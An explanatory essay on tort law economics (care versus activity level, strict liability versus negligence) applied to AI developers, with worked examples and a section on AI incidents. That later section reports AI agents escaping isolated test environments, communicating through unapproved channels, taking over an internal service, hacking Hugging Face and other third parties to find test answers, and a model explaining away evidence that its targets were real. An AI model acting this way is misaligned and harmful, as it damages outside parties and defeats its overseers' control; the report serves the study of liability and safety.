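# Strict liability for AI when precautions cannot prevent misbehaviour: its effect on how much AI is deployed

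## What are care and activity level, and how do negligence and strict liability treat them?

Tort law determines when a person who harms someone else has to pay for it. Courts decide most accident cases under one of two rules. Under *negligence*, the person who caused the harm pays only if they did not take reasonable care, while under *strict liability* they pay even if they did. Negligence is the ordinary rule between strangers in American, English, French and German law, and strict liability covers a shorter list of hazards, including blasting and wild animals, according to *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (2002) by the economist Steven Shavell.

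The same choice now arises for companies that develop artificial intelligence. Developers may not be able to prevent AI systems from misbehaving, meaning that a system does something harmful that neither its developer nor its user intended. If no amount of testing would have stopped the harm, making the developer pay for it cannot do much to improve testing. It can still make AI more expensive to deploy, and so reduce how much people use it. To judge whether that would be desirable, we need the distinction that *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) draws between how carefully people do something and how much of it they do.

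### Driving carefully and driving less

*Sharing Residual Liability* gives the example of a driver, who can lower the risk to pedestrians by slowing down and staying sober, or by driving less often. Economists call the precautions a driver takes on the road *care*, and the number of miles or trips the *activity level*. For an AI developer, care covers testing, monitoring, isolation and alignment training (training meant to make a system do what its developer intends). The activity level is how many systems the developer trains and releases, and how widely people use them.

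*Expected harm* is the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss it would cause. Suppose one trip in ten ended in an accident that cost a pedestrian 100. Each trip would then carry an expected harm of 10, which the pedestrian bears while the driver gets the benefit of the trip. A cost like this, which falls on people outside a decision or sale and is not reflected in its price, is an *externality*. Economists who write about tort law tend to treat liability as a way to make the decision-maker bear that cost.

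Reasonable care requires only worthwhile precautions. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, the American judge Learned Hand wrote that a party is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden is smaller than the probability of the loss times its size. Harvard's *Economic Analysis of Alternative Standards of Liability in Accident Law*, an introduction for lay readers, applies this formula to a chimney whose sparks have a 1 per cent chance of doing $10,000 of damage to a neighbour's roof, an expected harm of $100. A coat of fireproof paint costs $30 and reduces the expected harm to $10. A second coat costs another $30 and removes the last $10. Although the two coats together cost $60 and save $100, a reasonable owner stops at one because the second costs three times what it saves. The remaining $10 is *residual harm*, the expected harm left after all worthwhile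 precautions, and the two liability rules differ in who bears it.

### Shavell's model

Shavell began with what he called unilateral accidents, which only the injurer can affect, such as a water main bursting and flooding a basement or a plane crashing into a house. To simplify, he assumed that people are risk-neutral, meaning that they treat a 10 per cent chance of paying $100,000 the same as a certain bill for $10,000. He also assumed that lawsuits cost nothing, courts measure care and losses correctly, and injurers can pay whatever they owe.

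Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, gives the model in compact form. Let x be what the injurer spends on care each time they engage in the activity, p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises, and h the loss if one happens. Let z be the activity level, say the number of trips, and u(z) the benefit the injurer gets from making z trips. Each further trip adds less benefit than the one before. Social welfare is the benefit of the trips minus what they cost everyone:

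u(z) − z(x + p(x)h)

The best level of care, X, is the one that minimises x + p(x)h. Because z multiplies the whole sum, X is the same for one trip as for a hundred. In a worked example from Shavell's textbook chapters, a trip without care has an expected harm of 15. Moderate care costs 3 and lowers the expected harm to 10, for a total of 13. High care costs 6 and lowers the expected harm only to 8, for a total of 14. Moderate care is therefore best, but it still leaves an expected harm of 10 on every trip.

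Under strict liability, the driver pays for every accident, so each trip costs the driver x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm. The socially optimal level of care, X, minimises this same sum, so the driver chooses X.

Now suppose the rule is negligence and the courts set the standard of due care at X. A driver who spends more than X gains nothing, since X is already enough to escape liability. A driver who spends less has to pay for accidents and so faces the full x + p(x)h, which by definition exceeds X + p(X)h and therefore exceeds X. In the example, no care costs the driver 15, moderate care 3 and high care 6. Both rules therefore lead the driver to take the same care. Shavell credits the first proof of this to the economist John Prather Brown, in 1973.

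Under strict liability, the judge has to establish that the driver caused the loss and how large it was. Under negligence, the judge must also determine how much care the driver took and how much would have been best.

The rules part company over the number of trips. The best number, Z, is the one at which the last trip is worth just as much as it costs everyone, or in symbols u′(Z) = X + p(X)h, where u′ is the extra benefit of one more trip. A careful driver under negligence pays for care and for nothing else, and so keeps adding trips until u′(z) = X. The residual harm p(X)h has dropped out of the calculation. It still happens, to pedestrians, but a pedestrian hit by a careful driver has no claim. Shavell's example puts numbers on this, with moderate care at every trip:

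| Trips | Total benefit | Cost of care | Expected harm | Driver's net gain under negligence | Driver's net gain under strict liability (equal to social welfare) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 40 | 3 | 10 | 37 | 27 |
| 2 | 60 | 6 | 20 | 54 | 34 |
| 3 | 69 | 9 | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| 4 | 71 | 12 | 40 | 59 | 19 |
| 5 | 70 | 15 | 50 | 55 | 5 |

Under negligence the driver makes three trips, because the third adds 9 in benefit and only 3 in care. It also adds 10 in expected harm to other people, so society would have been better off without it. Under strict liability the driver also pays an average of 10 in damages for each trip, and so makes only two. This 10 is the *liability charge*, the expected damages that strict liability adds to the cost of each unit of activity. The second trip is still worth making because it brings 20 in benefit and costs 13 in care and damages.

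With no liability, the driver in the example would take no care and make four trips, for a total welfare of 71 − 60 = 11. Negligence raises welfare to 30 and strict liability raises it to 34, so negligence achieves most of the possible gain here. The extra gain from strict liability grows with the residual harm, meaning the expected harm that remains when people take due care. Shavell contrasts mowing a lawn or playing catch, where due care leaves so little risk that it hardly matters how often people do it, with blasting and walking dogs of a vicious breed, which stay risky even with due care. If no precaution lowered the risk at all, all the expected harm would be residual.

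A court that can use only negligence can discourage some excess trips by requiring too much care. Shavell shows that the best negligence standard is generally above X. A little care beyond X costs only slightly more than it saves, and it makes every trip more expensive, so people take fewer. This is a clumsy substitute for strict liability because it reduces trips by wasting some effort on each one.

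When victims can also choose how much to do, neither rule is perfect. If drivers pay for every accident, a pedestrian who takes due care has no reason to consider accident losses when deciding whether to go for another walk. Drivers have no reason to consider those losses when deciding how much to drive if they never pay as long as they are careful. Shavell proves that no liability rule based on losses and on the two sides' care can give both sides the right incentive, because each would have to bear the entire loss. The choice therefore depends on whose activity it is more important to limit. The case for strict liability is stronger where injurers do something distinctive and dangerous while victims go about their ordinary lives, and Shavell thinks this helps explain why the law applies it to blasting and wild animals. The explanation fits only roughly, since the United States applies negligence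 to drivers who hit pedestrians while France and Germany apply strict liability.

### Sellers, strangers and customers

Most large-scale dangerous activities are run by businesses, which pass their costs on to customers. Shavell next replaced the driver with a firm in a competitive market, where the price settles at the cost of producing one more unit. The activity level is now the firm's output, which depends on how much customers buy.

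The first case is a firm whose victims are *strangers*, people who neither run the firm nor buy from it. In another of Shavell's examples, a product costs 10 to make. Care costs a further 2 per unit and reduces the expected harm to strangers from 9 to 3. The firm takes care under either rule. Under negligence the price is 12, because a careful firm pays no damages. Under strict liability it is 15, which includes the remaining expected harm of 3. Five customers value the product at 40, 20, 17, 13 and 11. At 15, the first three buy. At 12 the fourth buys too, getting something worth 13 to him that costs society 15. He may not know that strangers bear part of that cost. Similarly, if careful taxi firms do not pay for harm to the pedestrians their cars hit, fares are too low and people take too many rides.

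Under the model's assumptions, strict liability therefore leads to the right output when the victims are strangers. Expected damages of 3 raise the price by exactly 3 because the market is competitive.

When the victims are the firm's own customers, the price may not need correcting. A customer who knows that a water heater might burst counts that risk as part of its cost. Shavell defines the full price as the market price plus the losses the buyer expects to bear. With the same numbers as before, a careful firm that is not liable charges 12 and its customers add 3 for the risk, so the full price is 15. Under strict liability the market price is 15, and customers add nothing because they expect to be compensated. The same three people buy either way. A careless firm could charge as little as 10, but informed customers would add 9 for the risk, bringing the full price to 19, and would buy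 elsewhere.

All this depends on what customers know. Shavell works through the cases with restaurants and food poisoning:

| What customers know | Strict liability | Negligence | No liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risk at each restaurant | Right care, right number of meals | Right care, right number of meals | Right care, right number of meals |
| Only the average risk | Right care, right number of meals | Right care, right number of meals | Too little care |
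| Not even the average risk | Right care, right number of meals | Right care, wrong number of meals | Too little care, wrong number of meals |

In the second row, restaurants that face no liability neglect hygiene, because diners who cannot tell which kitchens are clean will not pay more for them. In the third row, diners who underestimate the risk eat out too often and those who overestimate it eat out too little, unless strict liability makes the price of a meal include its true cost. Even strict liability does not correct this when money cannot make up for the loss, so a diner who underestimates the chance of dying from a meal will still eat out too often.

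Shavell expects buyers to know the risks of hammers and bicycles fairly well and those of drugs and complicated machines poorly. Commercial customers, who buy often and in quantity, tend to know more than households. A business that buys an AI system that later destroys its records could have allowed for that risk in deciding what to pay, if it understood the risk. A company that never dealt with the developer, but whose servers the system breaks into, had no such opportunity, so the system's price will not reflect the danger to that company unless the law makes it do so.

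### Why courts seldom judge how much is too much

Courts could remove this weakness of negligence by treating an excessive amount of activity as a form of carelessness, but they rarely do. To decide how often a person should drive or walk the dog, a judge would have to know what each outing was worth to that person, which Shavell describes as practically unknowable in many cases. It is easier to decide that a dog that snaps at people should be on a leash. Excessive activity is also hard to prove. A witness may be able to say how fast a car was going when it hit someone, but is unlikely to know how many unnecessary trips its driver made that year. The victim would also need to show that the accident happened on one of those trips.

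The difficulty is even greater for firms. To set a factory's proper output, a court would have to compare production costs with the value that all the factory's customers place on the product, a task Shavell likens to running a centrally planned economy. The economist A. Mitchell Polinsky pointed out, in a paper that Shavell cites, that even if courts set the right output for each firm, too many firms would enter the industry. The standard would therefore have to govern the industry as a whole.

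Courts applying negligence do sometimes judge the activity itself. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, gives the example of a narrow mountain road covered in ice, where merely using the road may be negligent, however good the driving, unless the journey is very useful. A court can make that judgement because the danger is obvious and the benefit plainly small. Gilles (1992), in *Rule-Based Negligence and the Regulation of Activity Levels*, argued that American negligence law regulates activity much more than scholars had recognised, through rules about the time, place and extent of particular activities. If he is right, the gap between negligence and strict liability is narrower in practice than in the model.

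*Negligence and Insufficient Activity* more directly challenges the prediction that negligence leads to too much activity. It argues that injurers sometimes have a strategic reason to do too little. For instance, a firm might stay small so that the harm it could cause never justifies requiring it to buy an expensive piece of safety equipment. This possibility complicates the usual case for strict liability, but a careful defendant under negligence still has no reason to take residual harm into account.

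### Where care ends

Giuseppe Dari Mattiacci argues in the chapter *On the Definitions of Care and Activity Level* that the distinction is less obvious than the examples so far suggest, because any precaution can be described as both care and a reduction in activity. In his example, a man cycling home from work can take a long, safe cycle track or a short, dangerous route along the highway. Each highway ride benefits him by getting him home sooner and raises the risk of an accident, so riding there less often looks like a reduction in activity. But taking the track is also a precaution that takes him more time, which makes it care. The same goes for running fewer trains on a line.

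He proposes to define care as whatever courts examine in a negligence inquiry, and activity level as every other way of lowering the risk. The man's choice of route is care if the judge asks why he was on the highway, and activity level otherwise. The boundary then depends on how much it costs courts to get information. Each precaution that a court adds to its inquiry gives people a reason to take it, but also makes trials more expensive and mistakes more likely. He argues that courts should widen the inquiry as long as the benefit of the added incentive exceeds the added trial costs and mistakes, a point he later developed in the journal article *On the Optimal Scope of Negligence* (2006). The boundary moves as records improve, or as industrial processes become harder for outsiders to understand.

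Shavell remarked in 1980 that the activity level matters only because the standard of due care omits it, and that people will tend to get any other omitted variable wrong too. He gave the example of a firm's research into safety technology. Some omitted variables are precautions that courts cannot check, such as how often a driver glances at the mirror. Shavell (2018) notes that drivers may text at the wheel under negligence because they expect that nobody could prove it, whereas under strict liability they would pay for the resulting harm anyway. Strict liability therefore improves care that courts cannot see, as well as reducing the scale of the activity.

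Dari Mattiacci concludes that it is illogical to separate care from activity under strict liability, because an injurer who pays for everything weighs every measure in the same way. This seems to describe the injurer's reasoning correctly. But predicting the rule's effect on an industry still requires asking whether its members will operate more safely or operate less, and the ordinary meanings of "care" and "activity" are more useful for that than his.

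Some choices are hard to classify as care or activity level. A developer that declines to give an AI agent internet access takes a precaution, but also gives up a whole class of uses. Logs of what its systems do could make it much easier for a court to establish the number and kind of those uses than to establish how many trips a driver took in a year. By Dari Mattiacci's reasoning, some of what now counts as activity could then become care. The logs would not show how much use was worth the risk, which is also the harder part of the problem with driving.

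## What does strict liability do when no precaution lowers the risk?

In Shavell's model, spending more on care, x, always lowers the probability of an accident, p(x), at least a little. If care instead has no effect, p(x) is a constant p. Each task an AI system carries out then has the same chance of causing someone else a loss of h, whatever its developer spends on testing and monitoring. The best level of care minimises x + ph, and since ph doesn't depend on x, the best x is zero.

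When no precaution lowers the risk, a developer that takes no care is not negligent, so a negligence rule does not make it pay anything. Even if a court thought that the developer should have run some customary test, the victim would struggle to recover, because a defendant pays only for losses that its negligence caused. Shavell gives the example of a surgeon who botches an operation on a patient who would have died anyway. The surgeon is not liable, and neither is a developer that skips a test that would not have caught the fault.

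Under strict liability the developer pays ph per task in liability. It still spends nothing on care, since care would not reduce that amount. If a task costs c to produce and developers compete, the price is c under negligence and c + ph under strict liability, so people buy fewer tasks under strict liability.

### An example: tasks for AI agents

Suppose developers sell tasks carried out by AI agents, systems that work on a computer without step-by-step instructions. Each task costs $2 to produce. One task in 100,000 does $200,000 of damage to a stranger, such as a company whose records the agent deletes, so the expected harm is $2 a task. Buyers want 1 million tasks a year at $9 each, and another million for each dollar off the price (P = 10 − q, where P is the price in dollars and q is the number of tasks in millions a year). Assume for now that many developers compete, that every victim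 sues and collects, that courts award exactly what the victim lost, that lawsuits cost nothing, and that only the buyers benefit from the tasks.

Under a negligence rule, the price is $2 and people buy 8 million tasks. The most valuable task bought is worth almost $10 to its buyer and the least valuable just over $2, so buyers gain $4 a task on average, or $32m in total. About 80 tasks end in accidents, which cost strangers $16m. Net welfare is $16m.

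Under strict liability the price is $4 and people buy 6 million tasks. The 60 or so accidents cost $12m, which developers pay and recover through the price. Buyers gain $18m, strangers lose nothing, and net welfare is $18m. The 2 million tasks that no longer take place would have been worth $6m to buyers, but they would have cost $4m to produce and done $4m of harm.

Strict liability makes buyers $14m worse off and strangers $16m better off, a net gain of only $2m. That gain is the economic case for strict liability, but some people will favour the rule on grounds of fairness alone, since strangers have no part in the sale and no reason to subsidise it.

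### A precaution that halves the risk

Now suppose someone invents a monitoring tool that costs $0.50 a task and halves the risk, cutting expected harm from $2 to $1. Under negligence, a developer that doesn't use the tool is careless and pays for all its accidents, so its cost is $4 a task. With the tool, its cost is $2.50. Under strict liability, the tool lowers the developer's cost from $4 to $3.50, so developers adopt it under both rules.

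| | Price | Tasks a year | Expected accidents | Buyers' gain | Strangers' uncompensated loss | Net welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No useful precaution, negligence | $2.00 | 8.0m | 80 | $32.0m | $16.0m | $16.0m |
| No useful precaution, strict liability | $4.00 | 6.0m | 60 | $18.0m | 0 | $18.0m |
| Monitoring tool, negligence | $2.50 | 7.5m | 37.5 | $28.1m | $7.5m | $20.6m |
| Monitoring tool, strict liability | $3.50 | 6.5m | 32.5 | $21.1m | 0 | $21.1m |

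The tool raises net welfare by $4.6m under negligence and $3.1m under strict liability, whereas switching from negligence to strict liability once the tool exists adds only $0.5m. With the tool, the number of tasks differs between the rules by 1 million instead of 2 million, entirely because of the $1 of harm it does not prevent. If a tool removed the whole risk for $0.50, the price would be $2.50 under both rules and they would have the same effect. In general, the two rules lead to different prices only because of the risk that care cannot remove at a reasonable cost.

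The tool also moves output in opposite directions under the two rules. Under negligence, it makes tasks more expensive, because buyers pay for the monitoring while strangers get the benefit, and output falls from 8 million to 7.5 million. Under strict liability, it makes tasks cheaper, because it saves more in damages than it costs, and output rises from 6 million to 6.5 million. Strict liability therefore restricts an activity less as it becomes safer.

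### How much output falls

The cut in output depends on how buyers respond to price. If each extra dollar reduces demand by b tasks, strict liability cuts output by b × ph. Net welfare rises by half the liability charge multiplied by the cut, or ½ × b × (ph)². In the example, b is 1 million, so output falls by 2 million tasks and net welfare rises by $2m.

Suppose again that agents do 8 million tasks at $2 each, but that each $1 increase in price reduces demand by only half a million tasks, perhaps because most buyers are businesses that have built their work around agents. Strict liability then cuts output by 1 million tasks, and the gain is $1m. If each $1 increase reduces demand by 2 million tasks, because many people use agents for things they could easily do without, output halves and the gain is $4m. If buyers would pay any reasonable price, output and the number of accidents stay the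 same, and strict liability only transfers $16m a year from buyers to strangers.

The gain also grows with the square of the expected harm. If a task carried an expected harm of 2 cents, strict liability would raise the price by 1 per cent and cut output by 20,000 tasks out of 8 million. The gain would be $200 a year, which is too small to be worth pursuing. At an expected harm of $4 a task, strict liability leaves 4 million tasks and net welfare of $8m. Under negligence there are still 8 million tasks, and strangers' losses of $32m cancel out buyers' gains. Above $4, the trade does more harm than good under negligence, even though no developer is careless and every buyer is satisfied. At $8, strict liability raises the price to $10 and ends the trade, because no task is worth more than that to anyone.

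### The same result with a tax

A tax of $2 a task would lead to the same output, with a price of $4 and 6 million tasks. *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* (Shavell 2010) compares the two instruments in a model where the tax depends only on how much of the activity someone does. People who pay such a tax take no precautions, because precautions do not reduce it. The best tax equals the expected harm when nobody takes care, and it leads to the right amount of activity given that level of danger. The lack of precautions is a serious defect for oil tankers, because a trained crew or a pilot boat would make trips safer. Where precautions are useless, nothing is lost by not taking them, so a tax equal to the expected harm works as well as liability that victims always enforce.

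A developer that dislikes the risk of a $200,000 judgment can buy insurance, which turns liability into a regular charge. An insurer that breaks even will charge $2 a task. Liability insurance normally gives customers less reason to take care if the insurer cannot see how careful they are, but that problem does not arise when care cannot lower the risk. For liability to reduce deployment, though, the premium has to rise with the number of tasks. With a flat annual premium, one more task would again cost the developer $2, as it would without liability, so the developer would have no reason to run fewer tasks.

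The tax and the liability charge produce the same price, but the $12m a year goes to different people. Strangers receive it as damages under strict liability, while under the tax the state keeps it and strangers bear their own losses. Bearing those losses gives them a reason to protect themselves, for example by giving agents less access to their systems, and full compensation would weaken that reason. This is why Shavell noted in 1980 that negligence combined with a tax on the injurer's activity can lead both sides to behave well, which no liability rule can do alone.

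The tax also requires more knowledge in advance, because a tax authority must estimate expected losses, whereas a court needs to measure only the losses that happened. If the authority cannot tell dangerous tasks from safe ones, the best it can do is tax them all at the average expected harm. Suppose there are two kinds of task, each with the demand in the example, with expected harms of $1 and $3 per task. A tax of $2 leaves 6 million tasks of each kind. Strict liability leaves 7 million of the safer kind and 5 million of the more dangerous kind, and net welfare is $37m instead of $36m. A commentary published by the Institute for Law & AI similarly argues for liability over a tax on AI risk, because it is hard to tell how much a particular action by an AI laboratory adds to the risk, whereas harm that has happened will often be traceable to a particular system.

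### Too many developers

In the example so far, a developer that runs twice as many tasks causes twice as many accidents. Each additional developer can also add danger, for instance if its systems do harm during training and internal testing, before any customer uses them. *Strict Liability Versus Negligence in a Market Setting* (Polinsky, 1980) analyses a competitive industry of this kind, in which the damage each firm does depends on its care and not on its output, and firms enter as long as they can make a profit.

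To adapt the example to his model, suppose that a developer running q million tasks a year has costs of 0.1 + 10q² million dollars. Its average cost is lowest, at $2 a task, when it runs 100,000 tasks. Suppose also that each developer does $300,000 of harm to strangers every year, however careful it is and however many tasks it runs. Under negligence, the price is $2 and buyers take 8 million tasks, as before, from 80 developers. Together the developers do $24m of harm, leaving net welfare of $8m.

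If courts switch to strict liability, the price does not change at first. The damages are a fixed cost, so running one more task costs the same as before. The 80 developers keep selling at $2, and each loses $300,000 a year. Developers then close until, in the long run, 30 remain. Each runs 200,000 tasks to spread the damages over more tasks, and the price is $4. Buyers buy 6 million tasks, the harm falls to $9m and net welfare rises to $18m.

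Polinsky proved the general result that these numbers illustrate. While the number of firms is fixed, strict liability and negligence lead to the same price and both are efficient. Once firms can enter and leave, negligence makes the price too low and attracts too many firms, each smaller than it should be. Courts judge one defendant at a time and, in his words, "No firm can be held responsible for the number of firms in the industry." He added that if firms have different costs, strict liability may immediately drive out those with the highest costs, while negligence keeps them in business.

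Polinsky found, as Shavell did, that courts can partly make up for this by requiring a little too much care. That works less well here, because the whole cost of a useless precaution is wasted. If courts required each developer to spend $300,000 a year on pointless testing, the industry would shrink to 30 developers and the price would rise to $4, just as under strict liability. But the developers would waste $9m on testing, and net welfare would be $9m, barely more than the original $8m and half of what strict liability achieves.

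In the version of the example where each task carries the risk, requiring $2 of pointless testing per task would reduce output to 6 million and net welfare from $16m to $6m. It is also doubtful that courts could enforce such a requirement. Under the German approach that Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998) describe, a negligent injurer pays only for the damage beyond what would have happened with due care, so a developer that skipped useless testing would owe nothing.

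### What the result assumes

Strict liability produces the right output only if damages equal the harm. Under negligence, as Schäfer and Schönenberger point out, damages only need to be large enough to make taking care the cheaper choice. When no precaution works, careful developers never pay damages, so their size does not matter. Under strict liability, any error in damages changes the price. If courts awarded $100,000 for each $200,000 loss, the price would be $3, output would be 7 million and net welfare would be $17.5m, still more than under negligence. If they awarded $400,000, the price would be $6, output would fall to 4 million and net welfare would be $16m, the same as under negligence. Awards of more than twice the harm would make strict liability the worse rule.

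Damages may also fall short because victims cannot trace the accident to an agent, or because suing would cost too much. If half of the victims never sue, the developer's expected bill is $1 a task, just as when courts award half the loss. Damages also fall short, possibly by much more, if a developer cannot pay what it owes.

Shavell assumed that doubling an activity doubles its expected losses, though he thought his conclusions would hold without this assumption. Accidents also need not be independent. If one flaw in a model made hundreds of agents fail on the same day, the developer would go a long time without claims and then face a very large bill. The expected harm could still be $2 a task, and the right price still $4, but the developer would be less likely to be able to pay for the harm.

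The example also relies on competition to bring the price down to cost. A firm with market power already charges more than that and sells too little, so adding the liability charge can push output further from the best level. *Products Liability, Consumer Misperceptions, and Market Power* found that negligence is the better rule if market power is large enough, in a model where the victims are customers who underestimate the risk. A price of $4 may also be too high if people other than the buyers benefit from the tasks.

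The assumption that lawsuits cost nothing matters more when precautions are useless than in the usual argument for liability. In a version of his model where liability can affect only care, Shavell concludes that suits that don't change care are a pure waste, because they add legal costs and prevent no accidents. When precautions are useless, the only benefit to weigh against those costs comes from running fewer tasks, which is worth $2m a year in the example.

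He cites estimates that the liability system costs a dollar or more to run for every dollar that a victim receives. At that rate, each $200,000 accident would add $200,000 in legal costs. If developers paid all of it, the price would be $6, output would fall to 4 million, and net welfare would be $8m, half of what negligence achieves. The estimates cover the whole tort system, including disputes about who was careless, which strict liability avoids, so strict liability cases should be cheaper and easier to settle. But strict liability does better than negligence in the example only if legal costs stay below about $34,000 an accident, roughly a sixth of the estimated average.

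## Is it true that AI developers cannot prevent misbehaviour?

The example of the $2 task assumed that nothing a developer does can lower the risk. The law professor Gabriel Weil has argued something close to this. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he wrote that nobody knows how to build AI systems that stay safe however capable they become. In a manuscript from July 2026, he makes the stronger claim that some failures come from behaviour that "current science cannot predict or prevent", and that a court applying negligence therefore has no precaution to point to. The Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan quotes and disputes this claim in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*.

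The statement that developers cannot prevent misbehaviour could mean several things. The strongest claim is that no precaution makes any difference, as in the example. A weaker one is that nobody has found an effective precaution yet. Effective precautions may also exist but cost more than the harm they would prevent, in which case a reasonable developer would not take them. Precautions may lower the rate of misbehaviour but never to zero, however much the developer spends. Or they may work without anyone being able to check that they have.

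Evidence published in August and September 2026 suggests that the risk of misbehaviour falls as developers take more care, then levels off above zero at a point nobody can yet measure. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that no precaution makes a difference. Most of the evidence comes from the developers themselves, who chose what to test and what to publish.

### Training two versions of the same model

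In July 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed that Claude had broken into real organisations' systems during tests of its hacking ability. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model then reached a security company's database. According to the test instructions, there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

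In a follow-up assessment in September, Anthropic attributed part of the problem to what it calls biased reasoning. In the reasoning it wrote as it worked, Mythos 5 kept explaining away evidence that its targets were real. Anthropic then tested whether more alignment training would have reduced this tendency. It tested a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training in 12 simulated scenarios, in which an AI grader scored biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10. The copy averaged about 5.2. After further training with a wide range of alignment exercises, it averaged 2.8. In one kind of exercise, the task is impossible for a legitimate reason, and the model earns a reward only if it stops trying. The version that Anthropic released, which started from the same copy, averaged 4.1.

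This is close to a direct measurement of how care affects risk, although it measures a tendency rather than accidents. It also shows why a developer might leave out a precaution that works. Anthropic had early versions of a few of these exercises when it trained Mythos 5, so it trained one version of the model with them and one without. Its tests at the time showed only a small difference in alignment, within the range it had seen between training runs. There was weak evidence that the exercises made the model lazy, and employees found the version without them much more usable. Anthropic released that version and now calls the decision a mistake, because its estimates of the exercises' benefits and drawbacks both turned out to be wrong.

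*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* tested alignment training on a wider range of misbehaviour. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, working in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic, chose ten kinds, including deception, flattery, leaking private information and complying with disguised harmful requests. For each kind, five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for a training method to reduce it in a small open model. Each agent proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on one graphics processor, received a score on several public tests, and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The score was the share of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect result that the method had closed. The researchers hid one further test from the agents to check that the improvement was not specific to the tests they were practising on.

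For all ten kinds of misbehaviour, the top-scoring method beat the original model on the hidden test, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, according to a summary by Anthropic, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and human researchers closed 20 per cent. Most of the humans submitted only one idea and could not revise it after seeing results, so the comparison is weak evidence of what they could have done with more time. The success of the agents' methods matters more than this comparison to whether developers can prevent misbehaviour.

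Chen and colleagues also tested something closer to a developer's real task by having Claude Sonnet 5 choose training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best result scored 65 per cent on a simulated audit of all ten kinds of misbehaviour. The released Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full training, scored 72 per cent. The cheaper method achieved most of what full training did, though neither came close to a perfect score.

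The study used public tests as a stand-in for behaviour in real use, and it did not check whether the gains survive long further training on other tasks. The agents could work only on failures that people already knew how to measure, and the researchers list rare and unknown failures as a gap. All ten winning methods also lowered scores on a test of following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Each drop was within the margin of error, but the fact that all ten scores fell suggests that the models lost some usefulness.

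### How much of the Hugging Face breach was preventable?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were apparently looking for the answers to the test. According to OpenAI's August technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained working credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's own systems, where, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they could read 956 stored secrets.

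OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents from breaking into Hugging Face's servers. In late May an internal team saw agents communicating through an unapproved channel and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, investigators linked it to the hacking test, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 4 July the agents' activity brought down an internal service. OpenAI found that the agents had taken over the service, blocked the route they had used and restarted the tests on 7 July. By the next day agents were on the internet again, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI did not link the intrusion to its agents until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

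If OpenAI had stopped the tests on 27 June, or kept them stopped in July until it understood what had happened, this breach would almost certainly not have happened. OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner. An industrial firm whose alarms went off three times before an accident would struggle to persuade a court that the accident was unavoidable.

Other precautions would have helped too. OpenAI had switched off some of its safeguards for the test because it wanted to know what the models could do without them. It later found that the software and instructions it uses for customers could make models' attacks on infrastructure outside the task more than 100 times rarer. An automatic reviewer that customers can turn on would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs that OpenAI checked. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's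 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the unapproved channel. Leaving them out would have removed much of the pressure to cheat. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for probing their surroundings, and that such probing became more common during one of the training runs used to produce the main model.

These findings call for some caution, because OpenAI describes the 100-fold reduction as preliminary and it comes from a test that OpenAI designed after the event. The repair in early July also supports Weil's side. Engineers closed the route they knew about, and within two days the agents had found another through a previously unknown flaw. Fixing each failure as it appears may therefore do little to reduce the risk from a capable system, whereas proper isolation or stopping would have worked whatever the agents tried next.

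Switching the safeguards back on would also defeat the purpose of the test, which was to find out how dangerous the model was without them. A developer needs to know this before it decides how to protect a released version, so some of the risk is inherent in the testing. OpenAI therefore reduced its activity level while it improved its precautions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) mentions locking away the main model and delaying some large training runs, and Axios reported that the company was also delaying the release of Astra, its next model.

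Anthropic's incidents look at least as preventable. The company believes that none of the four would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. None of the instructions stated which systems the model was allowed to attack, though adding this would have taken almost no effort. When Anthropic reran parts of one incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often.

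### A floor that moves

Anthropic simulated some of these situations to see how newer models behave. In one, a model receives a hacking exercise that it can solve only by going outside the permitted systems. Anthropic counted the runs in which the model took a severely harmful action, such as breaking into a third party's system or deceiving a person. In another simulation, the model receives an ordinary programming task that it cannot finish without testing the limits of its isolated environment.

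| Claude model | Runs with a severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Runs with an attempt to leave the isolated environment |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Attempts to leave the environment have become much rarer, and Anthropic thinks one reason is that it removed training exercises that models could pass by cheating. There is no such trend in the hacking exercise, where Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 do far better than Mythos 5 but somewhat worse than Opus 4.6, an older and less capable model. Mythos 5.1 is the best of the eight models on one test and the third worst on the other, so the risk that remains after training depends heavily on the situation in which the model is used.

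Careless training can also raise the risk. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, none of the eight models attacked, but a variant of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat on its tasks attacked in 38 per cent of runs.

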